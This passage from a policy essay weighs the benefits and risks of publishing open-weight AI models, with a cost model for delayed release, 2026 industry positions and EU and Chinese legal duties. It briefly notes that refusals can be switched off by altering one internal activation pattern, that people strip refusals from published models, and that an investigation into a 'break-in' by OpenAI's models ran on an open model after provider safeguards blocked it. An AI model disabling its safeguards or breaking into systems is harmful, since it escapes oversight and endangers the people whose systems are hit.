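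The downside of waiting is that people go without the benefits of having the weights. A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential records to another company, and someone without a reliable internet connection can run a small one offline. Open models can also be cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for the closed Opus 4.6.

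Independent researchers need weights for some of their work, such as measuring a model's internal calculations, repeating a developer's experiments, and checking whether the model behaves as the developer says it does. Thinking Machines gives the example of researchers studying open models who discovered that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a model's response, and that changing a single pattern in the model's internal activity can switch refusals off. Developers of closed models benefit from knowing this too. Outsiders couldn't have found it through an API that allows only questions and answers, though access for vetted researchers might have been enough.

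Defenders sometimes need a model that no provider can restrict. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests, according to Axios, so it used GLM-5.2. An investigator who runs a private copy of a model doesn't have to get past a provider's filter. Providers could partly solve this by vetting defenders in advance, but a small organization may not have approval when an attack begins.

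Open weights also spread power more widely. If only a few companies control the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 showed that a government can also cut off every customer of a closed model. Open weights let companies in smaller countries build on advanced models and let speakers of neglected languages adapt them. These gains are hard to include in the waiting rule because they build up over years, and a delay of a few weeks loses only a small part of them, much less than a permanent refusal to publish would.

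Some supporters of open release add that rivals will release open-weight models anyway. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese labs as the world's default source of such models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalizing open models would give other countries the lead in them.

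A rival's release reduces the loss used in the waiting rule. Suppose the loss of 1,000 units would build up evenly over two years, and a rival will publish an equally dangerous model in six months. Holding the first model back then prevents only 250 units of harm. The six-week stage avoids an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.05 × 250 = 7.5 units, which is less than the 18 units lost by running it.

This argument depends on predicting which rival will publish, how soon, and whether its model will be as useful to attackers. Sometimes the prediction is safe, as when Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within about a month. But if several developers each publish because they expect the others to, they may all release models that none of them would have released alone. Rivals may also copy each other's caution. Z.ai's delay suggests that Chinese labs won't always publish as soon as they can.

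### What companies asked for in 2026

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 started a public dispute about whether the United States should restrict open models. On July 24, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies and investors, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". It argued that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on a single provider. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organizations by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

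The letter acknowledges that developers can't control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders still need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models have their own risks because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. It says protections should address "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but once someone has demonstrated harm from published weights, it is too late to withhold the model.

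OpenAI signed too, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). It did so three weeks before Brockman warned about GLM-5.3. The two positions are compatible, because someone can oppose broad restrictions and still think a particular release is dangerous.

Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei added that testing would have to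 be global to work, so China would have to take part.

Anthropic and the letter's signatories disagree most clearly about who gains from wide access. Amodei thinks attackers may gain at least as much as defenders, especially in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while the defense takes years. Anthropic wants tests to settle such questions. Tests can show a model's abilities, but they reveal less about how quickly hospitals will get a vaccine or companies will install a software patch, so some of the disagreement would probably remain.

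The Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents business software companies, takes a third position. In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), BSA asks governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", meaning rules should depend on how an organization uses and manages a model. It also asks for guidance on checking where a model came from and public investment in shared defensive tools. BSA was still making its case to lawmakers in December, as reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

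BSA's principle suits a bank that builds a chatbot, because a regulator can find the bank and inspect what it does. It works less well for anonymous misuse, because nobody may ever learn who ran the model. The developer also acts when it publishes the weights, and that is the last step at which anyone can stop every copy.

All these organizations have a financial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells the processors that run open models, BSA's members build products on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that developers of closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as the presidential adviser David Sacks call this regulatory capture. These financial interests are a reason to examine each organization's argument carefully, but they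 don't make any of the arguments wrong.

### Legal duties for developers who cannot monitor use

A law that required every developer to monitor how people use its models would in effect forbid open release. The EU's AI Act doesn't require this, but it places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Tse and colleagues list four main duties that apply even under an open license: evaluating the model, testing it against attack, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting it with adequate cybersecurity.

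A developer can do the first two as thoroughly for an open model as for a closed one, if it does them before release. Cybersecurity matters only until publication, when the weights become available to anyone. Before then, a thief who takes the weights during a monitored stage ends that stage early.

The loss of detection weakens incident reporting more than any other duty. Tse and colleagues suggest some indirect methods. A developer that also serves its model through an API can study misuse there for signs of what people may be doing with private copies. It can also examine modified versions that others have posted and exchange warnings with other companies. The developer would still miss anything that left no public trace.

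The European rules also treat someone as a provider, with duties of their own, if they modify a model enough to significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This works for a company that retrains an open model and sells the result, but it is much harder to apply to someone who strips out the refusals and uploads the new version anonymously. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

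In China, a national standards committee has called on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about the risks of downloaded models and specify prohibited uses. These measures mostly influence people willing to follow instructions.

Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. But in September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbor, a type of rule that generally protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

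A safe harbor could suit open release if its conditions covered what a developer does before publishing, such as testing a copy of the model with its refusals removed or giving defenders early access. A regulator could check those steps while the developer could still decide not to release the model.
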